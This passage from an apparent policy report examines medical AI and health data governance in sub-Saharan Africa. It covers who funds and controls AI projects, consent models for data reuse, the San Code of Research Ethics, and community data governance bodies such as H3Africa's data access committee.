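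Nigerian clinics could have the same problem with equipment. Every Nigerian recording in the study came from a GE machine, and the trial team could not buy suitable ECG machines from suppliers in the country. A hospital that uses whatever its dealer stocks may get results closer to Pakistan's.

A larger share of the tool's alarms would also be false in routine use. About 7% of the women in the study had a weak heart, as did 59% of those the newer version flagged. Adedinsewo and colleagues estimate that if only 1% had one, screening 1,000 women would produce 34 false alarms and miss four cases. Only about six of the 40 women flagged would have a weak heart, and the other 34 would still take up a specialist's time.

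### Fields without African training data

The heart model succeeded in Nigeria without any African training data, so a model can work well for people who are poorly represented in its training data. Breast imaging is a harder case. Piso and colleagues know of no effort to build an AI model for breast cancer screening or diagnosis specifically for women in sub-Saharan Africa, although they describe several tools that Africans have developed or tested. They explain that African breast cancer projects have had to rely on images from elsewhere for initial training.

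MAMMOAI, a Kenyan model that reads mammograms, was trained mainly on a Saudi collection, with a small amount of Kenyan data added, because no larger African collection was available. It was 98% accurate on the most common category, scans showing nothing suspicious. But it scored about 0.61 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of true cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and that weights rare and common categories equally. It therefore did poorly on the rarer categories, where the cancers are likely to be. The low score might come from having too few training examples from any country, and more Kenyan scans would help with that only if they included enough tumours.

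South Africa has gone further with testing. Researchers there screened 1,617 women at a public clinic in Gauteng with a hand examination and Breast AI, a tool that the national regulator has approved. Piso and colleagues report that the tool showed promise for finding cancers earlier and avoiding unnecessary referrals, but they do not report how many cancers it missed.

African developers do not always publish tests of their tools either. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* (Segun-Omosehin, Omiye and colleagues, 2025) lists five health companies in Kenya whose products use AI, including an app that reads microscope slides and another that estimates blood pressure from video. The study found little or no data on whether the tools work, and no published validation in Kenya or any other African country.

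External collection has improved African representation in medical AI most for HIV. The model that predicts which Kenyan patients will stop treatment was trained on hundreds of thousands of records from an American-funded system. No collection of African breast scans is that large, so part of the complaint about representation in breast imaging is that outsiders collected too little.

### Who decides which AI gets built

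The evidence on control is mostly about who did what in particular projects. The table compares four of them.

| Project | Pays or leads | Gathers the data | Hosts or analyses it | Can use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for the Demographic and Health Surveys | Gates Foundation and a few other donors | National statistics offices | ICF | Anyone, if ICF keeps the tools non-proprietary as planned |
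| Heart screening in Nigeria | Mayo Clinic | Nigerian teaching hospitals | Mayo Clinic | Customers of Anumana, the American company that developed the ECG model |
| AFRICAI collection of medical images | An open data initiative linked to MICCAI, an international research conference | Hospitals and researchers who choose to contribute | A public repository | Anyone |
| Kenyan HIV treatment model | US government, which paid for the record system | Kenyan clinics | Kenya's national data warehouse | Anyone with a copy of the decision tree |

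The survey tools are the clearest example of data holders choosing what to build. ICF, which holds the archive, is developing one tool to process raw interviews faster and another to answer questions about the data in ordinary language. A third tool drafts national reports. Its developers trained a model on 40 years of countries' final reports, leaving out Lesotho's, and then gave it standard tables. The model drafted a 16-chapter report that PRB describes as 86% accurate against the one Lesotho had published.

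PRB does not explain how ICF measured accuracy. If the figure means that one statement in seven was wrong, a statistics office would have to check every line, though that might still be quicker than writing the report from scratch. The tools are meant to let countries do more of the work with less outside help, but ICF and its funders chose to build the model, which was trained on reports that national offices wrote.

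The complaint about control applies less clearly to the heart model, because Anumana had American data and did not need African data to build its product. The Nigerian hospitals contributed evidence that AI screening works, which is valuable to anyone selling it. Mayo Clinic's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled digital stethoscope can help diagnose peripartum cardiomyopathy* reports that the stethoscope tool has FDA approval and is now on sale in the United States. The Nigerian hospitals could reasonably have asked for a low price in return for their part in the trial, even though the model was not trained on their patients' records. With MAMMOAI the situation was reversed, because Kenyan developers decided what to build with images that a Saudi institution had gathered.

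Funding often matters more than who holds the data. Turon, Hlozek and colleagues (2025) write in *Addressing infectious diseases in Africa by accelerating drug discovery through data science* that African drug research depends on international funders to set its priorities, and that most, if not all, of the AI work on antimicrobial drugs began outside the continent. Sub-Saharan Africa spends about 0.5% of its economic output on research, compared with a world average of 1.8%. But foreign funding has not always pushed African scientists aside. A centre at the University of Cape Town worked with the Medicines for Malaria Venture, an international partnership, on the first drug candidate of its type that scientists discovered and took into clinical development entirely within Africa.

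The Gates Foundation has become one of the most influential funders of health AI for poorer countries. In September 2026 it committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). It also works with the companies that make the most widely used models. It launched Horizon 1000, a $50 million health initiative, with OpenAI (allAfrica 2026, *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?*), and has a $200 million partnership with Anthropic (Rinaldi 2026, *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA per salvare la salute*).

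Gates argues that Africa should get AI early because the health gap will widen if rich countries benefit first, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). This is a serious argument in places with few doctors, where the alternative to an imperfect tool may be no advice at all. Early use also means African patients will be among the first to encounter a tool's mistakes, which is a good reason to test it on them before the rollout. The Gates Foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop that savings from AI could not make up for the billions that governments had cut from global health.

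The same foundation now funds the survey archive, the AI tools built on it, a network of African drug researchers and AI in clinics. By choosing what to fund, it can influence which AI gets built without holding any patient records. Critics of outside control are therefore right that outsiders make many of the decisions, but they put too much weight on data as the reason.

### Computing, hosting and base models

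If the public hospital with 50,000 chest X-rays owned them outright and wanted to build its own tuberculosis model, it would first need powerful processors, steady electricity and engineers who know how to use the processors. Yakubu and colleagues write that many African health institutions lack the processors and fast internet connections. They suggest sharing local datasets with better-equipped institutions, which would train the models. This would produce a model, but a copy of the data would leave the hospital, and the institution training the model would make many of the design choices.

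Renting computers over the internet is the usual alternative. Francisca Mutapi, a professor of global health at the University of Edinburgh, writes in Semafor that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and that companies handle an estimated 70% to 90% of its cloud traffic outside the continent. She argues that whoever stores and processes data is often best placed to develop the models and earn the money.

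New data centres in Africa would bring computing closer to its users, but their location would not determine who controls them, just as storing patient records locally does not determine who controls the records. In *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging*, Addie and McNealy (2025) praise Kenya's partnership with Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, to build a billion-dollar centre that runs on geothermal power, as a way to anchor digital infrastructure in local conditions. Kenya would gain jobs and faster connections, but its say over who could use the computers, and at what price, would depend on the contract.

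The hospital might avoid most of the training by starting from a base model, a large general model that developers adapt to a narrower task. Celi and colleagues suggest this for places with little data, because adapting a model takes far fewer examples than training one from scratch. They put the cost of training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, at more than $10 million. Using a base model would spare the hospital that expense, which it could not afford.

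Base models therefore reduce health data poverty but create a new dependence. If the hospital's tool sends each X-ray to a company's model over the internet, the company can raise the price, change how the model behaves or withdraw it. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, and the hospital could run one of those on its own machine for as long as the machine lasted. It would still have had no say over the data used to train the base model.

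Addie and McNealy compared 80 messages on vaccines and maternal health from health ministries and local organisations in Nigeria and Kenya with 40 written by ChatGPT and a WHO chatbot. The AI messages were quicker to produce and sometimes used local metaphors, but they often lacked depth and contained language errors. The ministries' messages were more accurate, though they made little use of what communities already knew. Newer models may well write better, but owning every patient record in Nigeria would not let a ministry fix the chatbots' errors, because they come from the text used to train the base model.

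Dependence extends to the equipment. When devices broke down during the Nigerian heart trial, the makers' local teams had no working relationship with the American office and so could not repair or replace them. The digital stethoscope suited Nigerian conditions because it ran on a battery and gave its result on the spot, but a clinic that relied on one would still need a supplier to repair it.

Rwanda holds its own health data while working with foreign partners. In April 2025, its government launched a National Health Intelligence Centre that uses real-time health data and AI to improve services, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026). The Gates Foundation and OpenAI also run Horizon 1000 in the country. Holding its own data gives Rwanda something to bargain with, but the outcome depends on contracts. The most important terms would be whether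 a company may keep what health workers type into a tool, whether it may train AI on that data, and how long it must keep the tool running. Governments can easily overlook such terms, and Kenya's agreement with the United States does not mention AI training.

### Tighter control and the supply of data

Strict limits on sharing would make AI models harder to test and rare disorders harder to study. If a model catches around 80% of cases, researchers need roughly 250 confirmed cases to estimate that share to within about five percentage points. At the rate found in the Nigerian heart study, they would have to examine about 7,000 women to find that many cases, which a small country could hardly do alone.

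Building a model usually takes far more data than testing one. Turon and colleagues think it may be unrealistic to expect Africa to produce all the data that AI needs for drug discovery. Even in rich countries, large datasets are often too expensive for a single centre, and research groups working on malaria and tuberculosis already pool results from around the world. If African laboratories withheld their results, those projects would continue with less information about the strains and patients that matter most in Africa.

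Distrust can also reduce the supply of data. Yakubu and colleagues report that outside researchers often struggle to win the trust of local institutions and communities, and that complex approvals can delay or block a project. They propose prize competitions for the best African collections of brain scans, open only to hospitals that let others use their data. Hospitals would also have to prove that they followed privacy rules, and the paper's examples of these are European and American laws. Those examples may not reassure hospitals that already suspect foreigners of taking their data.

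Trust can be high when the people asking are familiar. At Lagos University Teaching Hospital, every eligible woman the staff screened agreed to join the heart trial. The researchers credit the COVID-19 pandemic, which had made patients more used to digital care, but dealing with their own hospital probably helped too. Control over data and distrust could each plausibly shrink datasets, but no one seems to have measured how many patients a national data rule or a scandal would add or remove.

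Some restrictions on sharing data do little to limit research. Israel's privacy law kept exact dates out of the 2026 heart study, so the Israeli hospital sent only the time between events, such as the number of days from an ECG to a birth. The researchers still included all 675 women from the hospital. Other countries can also withhold details that a study doesn't need and still take part.

Federated learning applies the Nairobi clinics' data-visiting approach to model training. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the changes to a coordinator, which combines them. Yakubu and colleagues regard this as a promising later step for African imaging, but it needs digital records, capable computers and a reliable connection at every participating hospital. Five of the six hospitals in the Nigerian trial still used paper records, and four used only paper.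 Many patients are missing from training data because nobody has digitized their records.

A government that cannot build models can still test them. Rana and colleagues describe a British scheme in which the National Health Service makes the final payment to an AI developer only if its product meets targets for accuracy and fairness on a national collection of chest images that the developer never sees during training. India has begun to publish its own graded datasets, starting with 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six cancer centres, under a licence that bars commercial use. Within a month, people had downloaded the dataset 738 times from the national AI repository.

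An African ministry could build such a test collection with a few thousand well-labelled images, far fewer than training would require, and keep it on a computer in its own building. It could then test each new tool on images from its own patients and machines before buying, and adjust the cut-off where that was the only fault. This would address both complaints without exporting any records. The collection would be hardest to use on a tool that a foundation offers for free, because a ministry that relies on the same foundation for other programmes may not want to report that the tool failed.

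## Individual consent and the interests of groups

A ministry that keeps X-rays to test AI tools still has to decide whether it needs the patients' permission. The patients agreed to an X-ray so that a doctor could treat them, and most have never heard of the tools. Even if they all gave permission, a published result could affect other people in the same town or ethnic group whom nobody asked.

### Specific, broad and tiered consent

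Informed consent requires that a person know what the research involves and be free to refuse. Suppose a woman in Lusaka gives blood and her medical history to a study of rheumatic heart disease. Ten years later, a company asks for the data to train an AI model that predicts heart failure, a use nobody had foreseen when she signed.

| Form of consent | What she agreed to | Whether the company can use her data |
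|---|---|---|
| Specific | One named study | Only if the researchers find her and she agrees again |
| Broad | Future research that nobody has planned yet, usually with an ethics committee's approval | Probably, if the committee approves and the form does not rule out companies |
| Tiered | The options she ticked, such as "heart disease only" or "no companies" | Only if her choices allow it |

Specific consent gives participants the most control, but researchers who need consent for a new study may not be able to find people who have moved or changed phone numbers. According to *Challenges in biobank governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, this could drastically reduce the number of usable samples. The people researchers did find would tend to have stable homes, so a model trained on their data might work worse for everyone else.

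Under broad consent, a participant has to trust whoever approves later projects. Carr and Littler (2015) write in *Sharing Research Data to Improve Public Health* that funders still need to develop the oversight that would make broad consent legitimate. A form that allows "future health research" also leaves unclear whether a company's commercial product counts as research.

*Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* notes that some ethicists recommend tiered consent for Africa because of its history of exploitation. Tiered consent works only if a participant's choices stay attached to her data each time someone copies it. Otherwise, a researcher who receives the file years later can't tell that she ruled out use by companies. Standard machine-readable labels would help. *Obtaining informed consent for genomics research in Africa* (Munung, Marshall and colleagues,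 2015) examined the consent documents of 13 projects in H3Africa, a large genetics programme. Seven used broad consent, five tiered and one specific.

SickleInAfrica, a mostly African group of researchers, set up a registry of people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, so that scientists elsewhere could study their records. It began enrolling patients in Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania, but none of the three countries' consent forms mentioned data sharing, according to *Establishing a Multi-Country Sickle Cell Disease Registry in Africa* (Munung, Nembaware and colleagues, 2019). The group stopped enrolment, rewrote the forms and went back to the patients it had already enrolled.

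The three countries also had different rules. Ghana and Nigeria allowed consent to unspecified future health research. Tanzania allowed consent only for specified studies, although its ethics committee approved the revised form. Tanzania's guidelines also limited shared data to academic and research purposes, which could keep Tanzanian records out of a company's product.

Many of the registry's patients are children, whose parents consent for them. The researchers plan to ask the patients themselves for consent when they turn 18. If they refuse, their data will be deleted from the registry, but not from research already under way. AI makes this limit more important, because deleting a record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

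### Using data without consent

Clinics count patients in their monthly totals without asking for consent, and data protection laws generally do not cover totals that identify nobody. If many people could opt out of the count, officials might miss an outbreak. During an outbreak, health workers can also report a named patient and trace the people she met without her permission, because her refusal could put others at risk.

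These reasons justify counting cases and tracing contacts, but do not automatically justify what happens to the data afterwards. For example, emergency work on a Guinean woman's Ebola virus led to Regeneron's drug without her informed consent. Maleche and colleagues note reports that Israel, Kenya, Mexico and Turkey presented some of their COVID-19 data work as contact tracing when officials were in fact examining people's private communications. A stricter rule could let officials use the data for the emergency but require a new legal basis or fresh consent for anything later.

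Some ethicists would also waive consent for disease registries because the risk is low and asking everyone is difficult. Munung and colleagues think this argument may be stronger for registries that serve policy or administration, but conclude that health research still requires consent.

AI developers often avoid seeking consent by using de-identified records. Nobody sought consent from the Kenyan patients whose records were used to train the HIV treatment model, so the choice between broad and tiered consent made no difference to them.

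### Why individual consent may not be enough

In a hypothetical ethnic group of 50,000 people with recognisable surnames, a thousand volunteer for a genetic study of kidney disease. All of them understand the study and agree freely, and nobody leaks their names. The researchers find that 30% of the volunteers carry a variant that raises the risk of kidney failure, compared with 10% of people in neighbouring groups. An insurer reads the paper, adds surnames to its pricing model and charges everyone in the group more.

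If the volunteers are typical, 35,000 people now pay more because of a variant they do not carry, and 49,000 of those who pay more never took part in the study. A woman who refused is no better off than her sister who agreed, and having one fewer volunteer would not have changed the result.

The example shows that flawless individual consent can leave a group unprotected, but not that the group should have been able to stop the study. A law against pricing insurance by surname or ancestry would protect all 50,000 people and preserve a finding that could help doctors treat the 15,000 carriers early. The case for group approval is strongest where no such law exists or is enforced, because approval may then be the group's only chance to set limits.

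Kabata describes how researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from about 100 members of the Havasupai tribe in 1990. The consent form referred to "behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers had spoken only of diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The tribe considered this research demeaning and contrary to its account of its origins. It found out in 2003 and sued. In 2010 the university's governing board paid $700,000 and returned the remaining blood.

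The later findings affected the whole tribe, but the members who gave blood also did not think they had agreed to those studies. Clearer individual consent could have prevented much of the dispute, so the case is weaker evidence for group consent than people often think.

Individuals also have little power to bargain. A company with 600,000 records loses almost nothing if one patient demands better terms and walks away. Groups can get better terms. In 2003 the South African San Council won a share of the benefits from hoodia, a plant that the San, the indigenous hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, had long used to suppress hunger. An organisation can negotiate terms for everyone and still let each person decide whether to take part, much as a union can negotiate wages without forcing anyone to take the job.

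A patient may also consent because she fears that refusing will cost her treatment. Group approval does little to ease this fear and could make it worse, since she would have to refuse her leaders as well as her clinic. It would help more if someone other than her nurse asked her, after she had received her drugs, and told her plainly that her care would continue either way.

### The San Code of Research Ethics

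In 2010 an international team published a paper in the journal *Nature* with genetic sequences from four elderly San people in Namibia. The four could not read, so they gave verbal consent on video. Ethics boards at three universities had approved the project, and Namibia's health ministry had permitted the sampling. In a supplement to the paper, the researchers wrote that a feeling of inferiority had led many San women to seek higher status by marrying men from other groups. They also speculated that the San hear better than Europeans.

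San leaders asked why nobody had consulted them and how the researchers had explained the study to the elders. The researchers refused to give details of the consent process, citing the ethics approvals. One researcher argued that the decision belonged to the individual because the study concerned that person's own DNA. Unlike in the Havasupai case, the main objection was that individual consent, even if valid, could not cover statements about a whole people.

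San leaders found the word "Bushmen" demeaning, but the researchers replied that the participants had chosen it. Kabata notes that scholars disagree about the case. One judged that the team had met the ethical requirements for consent, while another doubted that the elders could have understood a complex study explained in a foreign language.

San leaders then wrote their own rules with help from lawyers, ethicists and geneticists. They published the South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017), the first such code by an indigenous group in Africa. Under the Code, researchers should:

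- approach San leaders before the research starts and involve them from the design to the publication;
- explain the study, its funding and its possible harms in plain language;
- protect individuals' privacy and keep their promises to report back;
- discuss benefits in advance, which may include jobs, training or a part in the research.

Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped to write the Code, asked researchers to "come through the door, not the window". By the door he meant the San Council. The Council can refuse to work again with an institution that breaks the Code and, in extreme cases, may list unethical researchers in a "black book". These penalties matter much less to an AI developer who downloads San genomes from a public database than to a scientist who needs to return to the community.

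The Code also has a limited mandate. Akst reports in *San People Write Ethical Code for Research* that it came from the leaders of three groups representing around 8,000 people, while Koot (2024) puts the total San population at about 130,000 across five countries in *The San people of southern Africa*.

### Whether researchers have kept to the Code

Nobody seems to have checked systematically how many researchers follow the Code. In *The San Code of Ethics Versus International Ethical Guidelines*, 12 biomedical researchers in South Africa saw important similarities between the Code and the international rules. That makes them less likely to reject the Code on principle, but it does not show that they comply. *The genomic prehistory of peoples speaking Khoisan languages*, a genetics review, calls the Code a model for research but adds that "ethical difficulties continue to arise".

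*The limitations of research codes and contracts* (Koot, Grant and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account, written by ethnographers and San co-authors from their own experience. In 2019 one researcher tried to follow the Code before working with the ǂKhomani, a San group in South Africa. The Council did not answer her messages, so she travelled there to meet its representatives. They criticised her supervisor for presenting his findings to another local body, although he had done so because the Code requires feedback and the Council had not replied to him either. She gave up after four weeks without a decision.

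In Namibia, some community organisations did not know about the older research contract that the Council now uses to apply the Code. These cases suggest that some failures to comply come from a lack of staff and clear procedures on the San side, not only from careless researchers. However, the ethnographers have an interest in easier access, and their cases may not be typical. San leaders had hoped to build an online approval system but needed money for it.

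### When a group overrules its members

The same researcher also saw how group approval could affect people with little power. The Council told her that she could not meet "uneducated" members of the community and that it had to approve everyone she interviewed. Several ǂKhomani said they would talk to her only if she had an official letter, because they feared punishment. One family refused to work with another researcher who had a contract signed by the Council, which they felt did not represent them. They later agreed on a contract of their own.

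The danger is greater when a study concerns something that leaders would rather not discuss. If village councils run by men could have vetoed the questions about violence against women in The Gambia's household survey, people might never have learned how common that violence was. Requiring a village to approve each person's part in a study may also force a woman with HIV to reveal her illness to the neighbours she most wants to keep it from.

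Supporters of group consent can reply that it adds to individual consent rather than replacing it. If researchers need both, a person can still refuse after her leaders have agreed, but she cannot join a study they have rejected. The South African San Institute's Code requires respect for both individuals and the community, but it does not specify what should happen when they disagree.

A second reply is that the group should match the subject of the data, so that an association of people living with HIV, rather than the village, would speak for HIV patients. This avoids exposing patients to their neighbours, but the association may still overlook its least powerful members, such as prisoners or sex workers.

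The most convincing reply is to limit what the group decides. It could negotiate benefits, approve commercial reuse and comment on how researchers describe it, while each adult decided whether to take part. In the kidney example, the group could insist that the paper not name it, and the insurer would then have no surnames to use. Some findings would still reveal the group, especially if it was small, and the group could not stop them. Koot and colleagues also want rules that leave individuals free to make their own choices, and want more San people to have a say in writing them.

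### What researchers and participants say

Brown, Chabilall and colleagues (2024), in *Trust as moral currency*, held online interviews with 16 health researchers from 16 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between July 2022 and April 2023. The interviewees mostly favoured sharing data, but only under clear rules and with partners they trusted. Many wanted national laws to come first because institutions cannot bind outsiders. One wanted a data protection act in place before anyone wrote guidelines on sharing.

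The researchers worried about their own position as well as their participants'. One proposed that researchers get two or three years to publish before others could use their data, and that anyone wanting to reuse it should ask the original investigator, which would give the investigator something like specific consent. The same researcher said participants should know that others will receive their data, especially genetic data that could identify their community. Another described giving half of a prize to the San Council after publishing research on the San.

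One person cannot represent a country's researchers, and the interviewers found many participants through their own networks. The sample came mostly from English-speaking countries and included no patients. The interviews show some of the concerns that experienced researchers have, but not how common those concerns are.

Studies that did ask participants and other lay people found more support for broad consent than its critics might expect:

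| Country | People asked | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi and South Africa | 78 people, in 34 interviews and six focus groups | 23 of the 34 interviewees and four of the six groups preferred broad or tiered consent to specific consent |
| Zambia | 18 participants in a heart disease study, five staff and three people who had refused to join | Broad consent was generally reasonable if researchers explained why they were storing samples |
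| Nigeria | Focus groups of lay people | Half preferred broad consent, a quarter restricted consent and a quarter tiered consent |

The first result, from *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*, groups broad and tiered consent together, though they give people quite different amounts of control. Some participants chose more than one form of consent. They pointed out that it would be expensive to collect new samples for every study and destroy what was left over.

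In Zambia, some people wanted later research to be limited to the disease originally studied, according to *Use of broad consent and related procedures in genomics research*. A model for heart failure might meet that condition, but a model that set insurance prices would not. In Nigeria, according to *Qualitative study of knowledge and attitudes to biobanking among lay persons*, supporters of broad consent also wanted some control, and one would agree only after the federal health ministry had approved the research. A participant who preferred tiered consent wanted researchers to ask again because "you may be doing something that will not favour me".

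These studies were about stored samples and genetic research, so people might answer differently about a company that trains AI on their clinic records. Even so, the studies suggest that many people do not insist on approving every project, as long as they know the purpose and trust whoever is in charge.

### Reports of refusals in Kenya

Kenya's agreement with the United States may have damaged that trust. In *Datakolonialisme* (Spillebeen, 2026), Nelson Amenya, the activist who published a draft of the deal, said without giving figures that many Kenyans then refused to share data with the community health workers who visit their homes. He took this as a sign that people understood the risks.

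Some health workers have confirmed part of Amenya's account while blaming him for the problems they describe. Kenyans.co.ke's *Health Promoters Sue Whistleblower Amenya for Alleged Misinformation on Kenya-US Health Deal* reports that a group of community health promoters sued him on 10 December 2025, six days after the deal was signed. They said his claims were false and had led to fear, suspicion, hostility and resistance during their household visits.

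Some households probably did resist, since the two sides agree on this and little else. Whether "many" refused is unknown, because neither side has published a count and both have reasons to exaggerate. It is also unclear what people were refusing. Some may have objected to the deal itself, and others to terms it did not contain. Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals*, for example, described data sharing for up to 25 years, while Kenya's signed agreement runs for seven.

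The health workers' visits primarily serve Kenyan patients, so a household that turns them away may lose some of its own care. Refusing a visit also could not remove anyone's existing records from the national systems. No one had offered people who distrusted the deal a way to refuse American access to their data while keeping the visits.

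## How communities could govern health data

Kenyan households that distrusted the American health deal could turn a health worker away, but they had no seat on any body that decided who could see their records. Community data governance, in which the group the data describes makes or helps make decisions about its use, would give them a seat. The table lists the main models, roughly from least to most community power.

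| Model | What the community can do | In African health data |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions before a project starts | In use |
| Advisory board | Comment while a project runs | Familiar in medical research; mostly a proposal for data science |
| Data access committee | Vote on requests, if it has seats | H3Africa's committee is working; SickleInAfrica planned one in 2019 |
| Community licence | Write terms for every user | No well-documented case |
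| Data cooperative | Vote on the rules and elect managers | No well-documented case |
| Data trust | Hold trustees to a legal duty | No well-documented case |
| Analysis in place | Keep the records and answer questions about them | Trials, including the one in Nairobi clinics |

With analysis in place, nobody else receives a copy of the records. But it is a technical method, so somebody still has to decide which questions to allow, and any of the bodies described above could do that.

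### The CARE principles and open data

Many supporters of community governance start from the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published in 2019 for data about indigenous peoples. The principles are easiest to understand through an example, such as a set of chest X-rays from an indigenous group:

- Collective benefit: the group gains from the data, for instance through earlier treatment for tuberculosis.
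- Authority to control: the group decides on the data's use through its own institutions.
- Responsibility: researchers account to the group for what they do with the X-rays and help its members learn to use them.
- Ethics: researchers weigh harms and benefits from the group's point of view, including those of later uses.

Research funders more often ask for FAIR data, which is findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A FAIR set of X-rays would appear in a public catalogue, use standard disease codes and come with clear instructions on how to request access. Panji and colleagues write that researchers in Africa, especially new ones, need guidance on applying both sets of principles.

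FAIR and CARE are compatible because "accessible" does not mean open to everyone. A dataset can meet the FAIR standard even if a committee refuses most applications to use it. CARE conflicts with fully open data, which anyone can download without asking. The Ebola sequence from Guinea, for example, was easy to find and reuse, but Guinea had no authority to control it.

CARE is a set of principles written for indigenous peoples, not a law. In Africa, that term usually refers to groups such as the San, not to whole national populations. Applying CARE to the residents of a district or to people with HIV extends it to groups that may have no institutions of their own through which to control their data.

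### Consultation and advisory boards

In a consultation, researchers describe a planned project, collect opinions and then make the decision themselves. *Ethical considerations for biobanking and use of genomics data in Africa* reports that communities are more receptive when researchers plan ahead and work through existing leaders and customs, for example at a durbar, a public gathering in Ghana. The project usually pays for the meetings. Ethics guidelines may call for these meetings, but residents rarely get a promise they could enforce in court. Residents who are ignored can complain to the ethics committee that approved the project.

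Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods (2021), in *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*, examined how British and North American biobanks involve the public. UK Biobank consulted people in the 2000s about its consent procedure and ethics rules, but critics complained that the consultations left no room to question the project's basic assumptions. In British Columbia, 25 people spent two weekends listening to experts and discussing how to design a biobank. They strongly agreed that its governing body should be independent of funders and researchers, but their views varied more on who should sit on it.

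An advisory board continues to meet after a project has begun. The Mayo Clinic's biobank in the United States has a board of 20 people from the local community. The clinic does not have to follow its advice but often does. The board's two co-chairs, one of them a community member, also vote on the committee that decides on access. A similar board for Michigan's collection of newborns' blood spots meets twice a year, but there is little published evidence on whether it has changed any decisions.

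*The many faces of the big data revolution in health* (Moodley and Rennie, 2023) introduces several proposals for sub-Saharan Africa. One would adapt existing community advisory boards to data science. Another would create ethics advisory committees of people who represent community interests, and a third would use public contests to gather ideas. Existing ethics committees could use this support, as Adebamowo and colleagues warn that they may lack the expertise to judge data science projects. Lay members would need training, or they might approve whatever the engineers recommended.

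Boards like these usually get their funding from the project or hospital they advise. If it ignores their advice, members can resign or go to the press, but they cannot stop a dataset from leaving.

### Data access committees

A data access committee approves or refuses each request for a dataset, so it can stop the data from leaving. H3Africa, the genetics programme, set one up in 2017.

A researcher who wants DNA samples searches H3Africa's online catalogue and sends the committee a request, with ethics approval and evidence of scientific review. The committee checks that the project fits the consent that participants gave. Under H3Africa's sample policy (2021), it also gives priority to applicants who work with African scientists and help build research skills in Africa. This priority lasts three years after a sample appears in the catalogue. After that, researchers anywhere can apply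 without an African partner. The committee's guidelines (H3Africa, 2020) are stricter, and outsiders can receive samples only if they work with African researchers. It is therefore unclear whether an outsider without an African partner can get samples after three years.

An approved researcher signs a contract and receives one vial per participant. She may not sell the samples, pass them on or try to identify the donors. She must send the genetic data she produces to the European Genome-phenome Archive and report on her work every year. Under H3Africa's data policy (2020), researchers who want existing data apply to the same committee and sign a data access agreement. An African committee therefore decides who may use data that a European archive stores. *Building blocks for better biorepositories in Africa* describes the biobanks in Uganda, Nigeria and South Africa that hold the samples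 until the committee releases them.

If a researcher breaks the contract, H3Africa ends it, and the researcher must return or destroy the samples. The committee may also refuse the researcher's later requests. The policy sets no fine and gives donors no compensation.

The rules also leave companies a lot of freedom. The policy bars anyone from using the samples themselves to manufacture a product, but it does not restrict products based on knowledge gained by studying them. A drug company could therefore use the samples to find a new way to treat kidney disease and owe the donors nothing. Priority goes to applicants who explain how their work will help African people, but the committee does not have to make sure that it does.

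H3Africa gave African scientists unusual control. Adebamowo and colleagues report that its rules called for African researchers to lead the funded studies and for African institutions to be the main recipients of the grants. Research participants have much less influence. H3Africa (2025) lists 12 committee members, besides representatives of the funders and the secretariat. Eleven are scientists, lawyers, ethicists and other specialists, and the other is a patient advocate from a network of genetic counsellors.

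The programme's funding has ended. The committee plans to become an African committee that oversees genomic data from many projects, and perhaps other kinds of data. The plan does not identify who would pay for it.

SickleInAfrica, the registry of people with sickle cell disease, planned to give patients more say. Munung and colleagues wrote in 2019 that its access committee would include representatives of patient support groups, along with researchers from inside and outside the registry, and would favour projects that involved the registry's own investigators. By then, support groups had attended all but one of the registry's general meetings and helped to design the enrolment documents, but had contributed little else. The researchers thought the groups first needed to understand what a registry was for.

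Some African institutions also distrusted one another. Sites with few data analysts did not want to share their records with better-equipped partners. The registry promised to train their staff, and its members preferred that each site's researchers lead any publication based on that site's data. Members were undecided about drug companies. Excluding them might slow the development of new treatments, while admitting them would require rules on patents and benefits that the group had not yet settled. The registry depended on money from the US National Institutes of Health. The 2019 paper describes a plan, so it does not show how the committee has handled real requests.

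An attendance rule could give patients on such committees more power. METADAC, a panel that controls access to data from eight long-running British studies, cannot make a decision unless at least one of its two members who have been study participants is present. A study of children in the Avon area of England requires two participants at meetings of its ethics committee, and a separate group of 30 participants meets every two months to comment on the study's design. H3Africa's successor could easily adopt an attendance rule. Milne and colleagues warn, however, that participants' seats may be only symbolic unless the committee has clear criteria for choosing members and defining their role.

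### Licences, cooperatives and trusts

A community licence sets terms before anyone receives the data, so no committee has to examine each request. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Terms of Care* with three organisations for people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each organisation had agreed to collect 400 photographs that AI developers could use to portray its members better. Its project leader then adapted a Creative Commons licence, a standard form of permission for sharing copyrighted work. The leader could require credit, forbid commercial use, exclude particular industries or demand respectful portrayal.

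The project leaders understood their options better afterwards, but still worried about how to find and stop misuse. The photographs were neither African nor medical. Copyright generally protects photographs but gives little or no protection to plain facts such as blood pressure readings. A licence for clinic records would therefore rely mainly on contract law, which binds only those who accept the terms. Writing a licence is cheap, but to enforce it the community would have to discover a breach and pay a lawyer.

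In a data cooperative, members pool copies of their own data and vote on the rules. A Kenyan patient could ask her clinic for a copy of her record and deposit it with a cooperative. Members would elect a board to handle requests, and might decide to charge companies but not universities. The cooperative would register under ordinary cooperative law and be funded by grants, membership fees or charges to data users. It could sue a company that broke its agreement, and members could vote out a board that sold data too cheaply.

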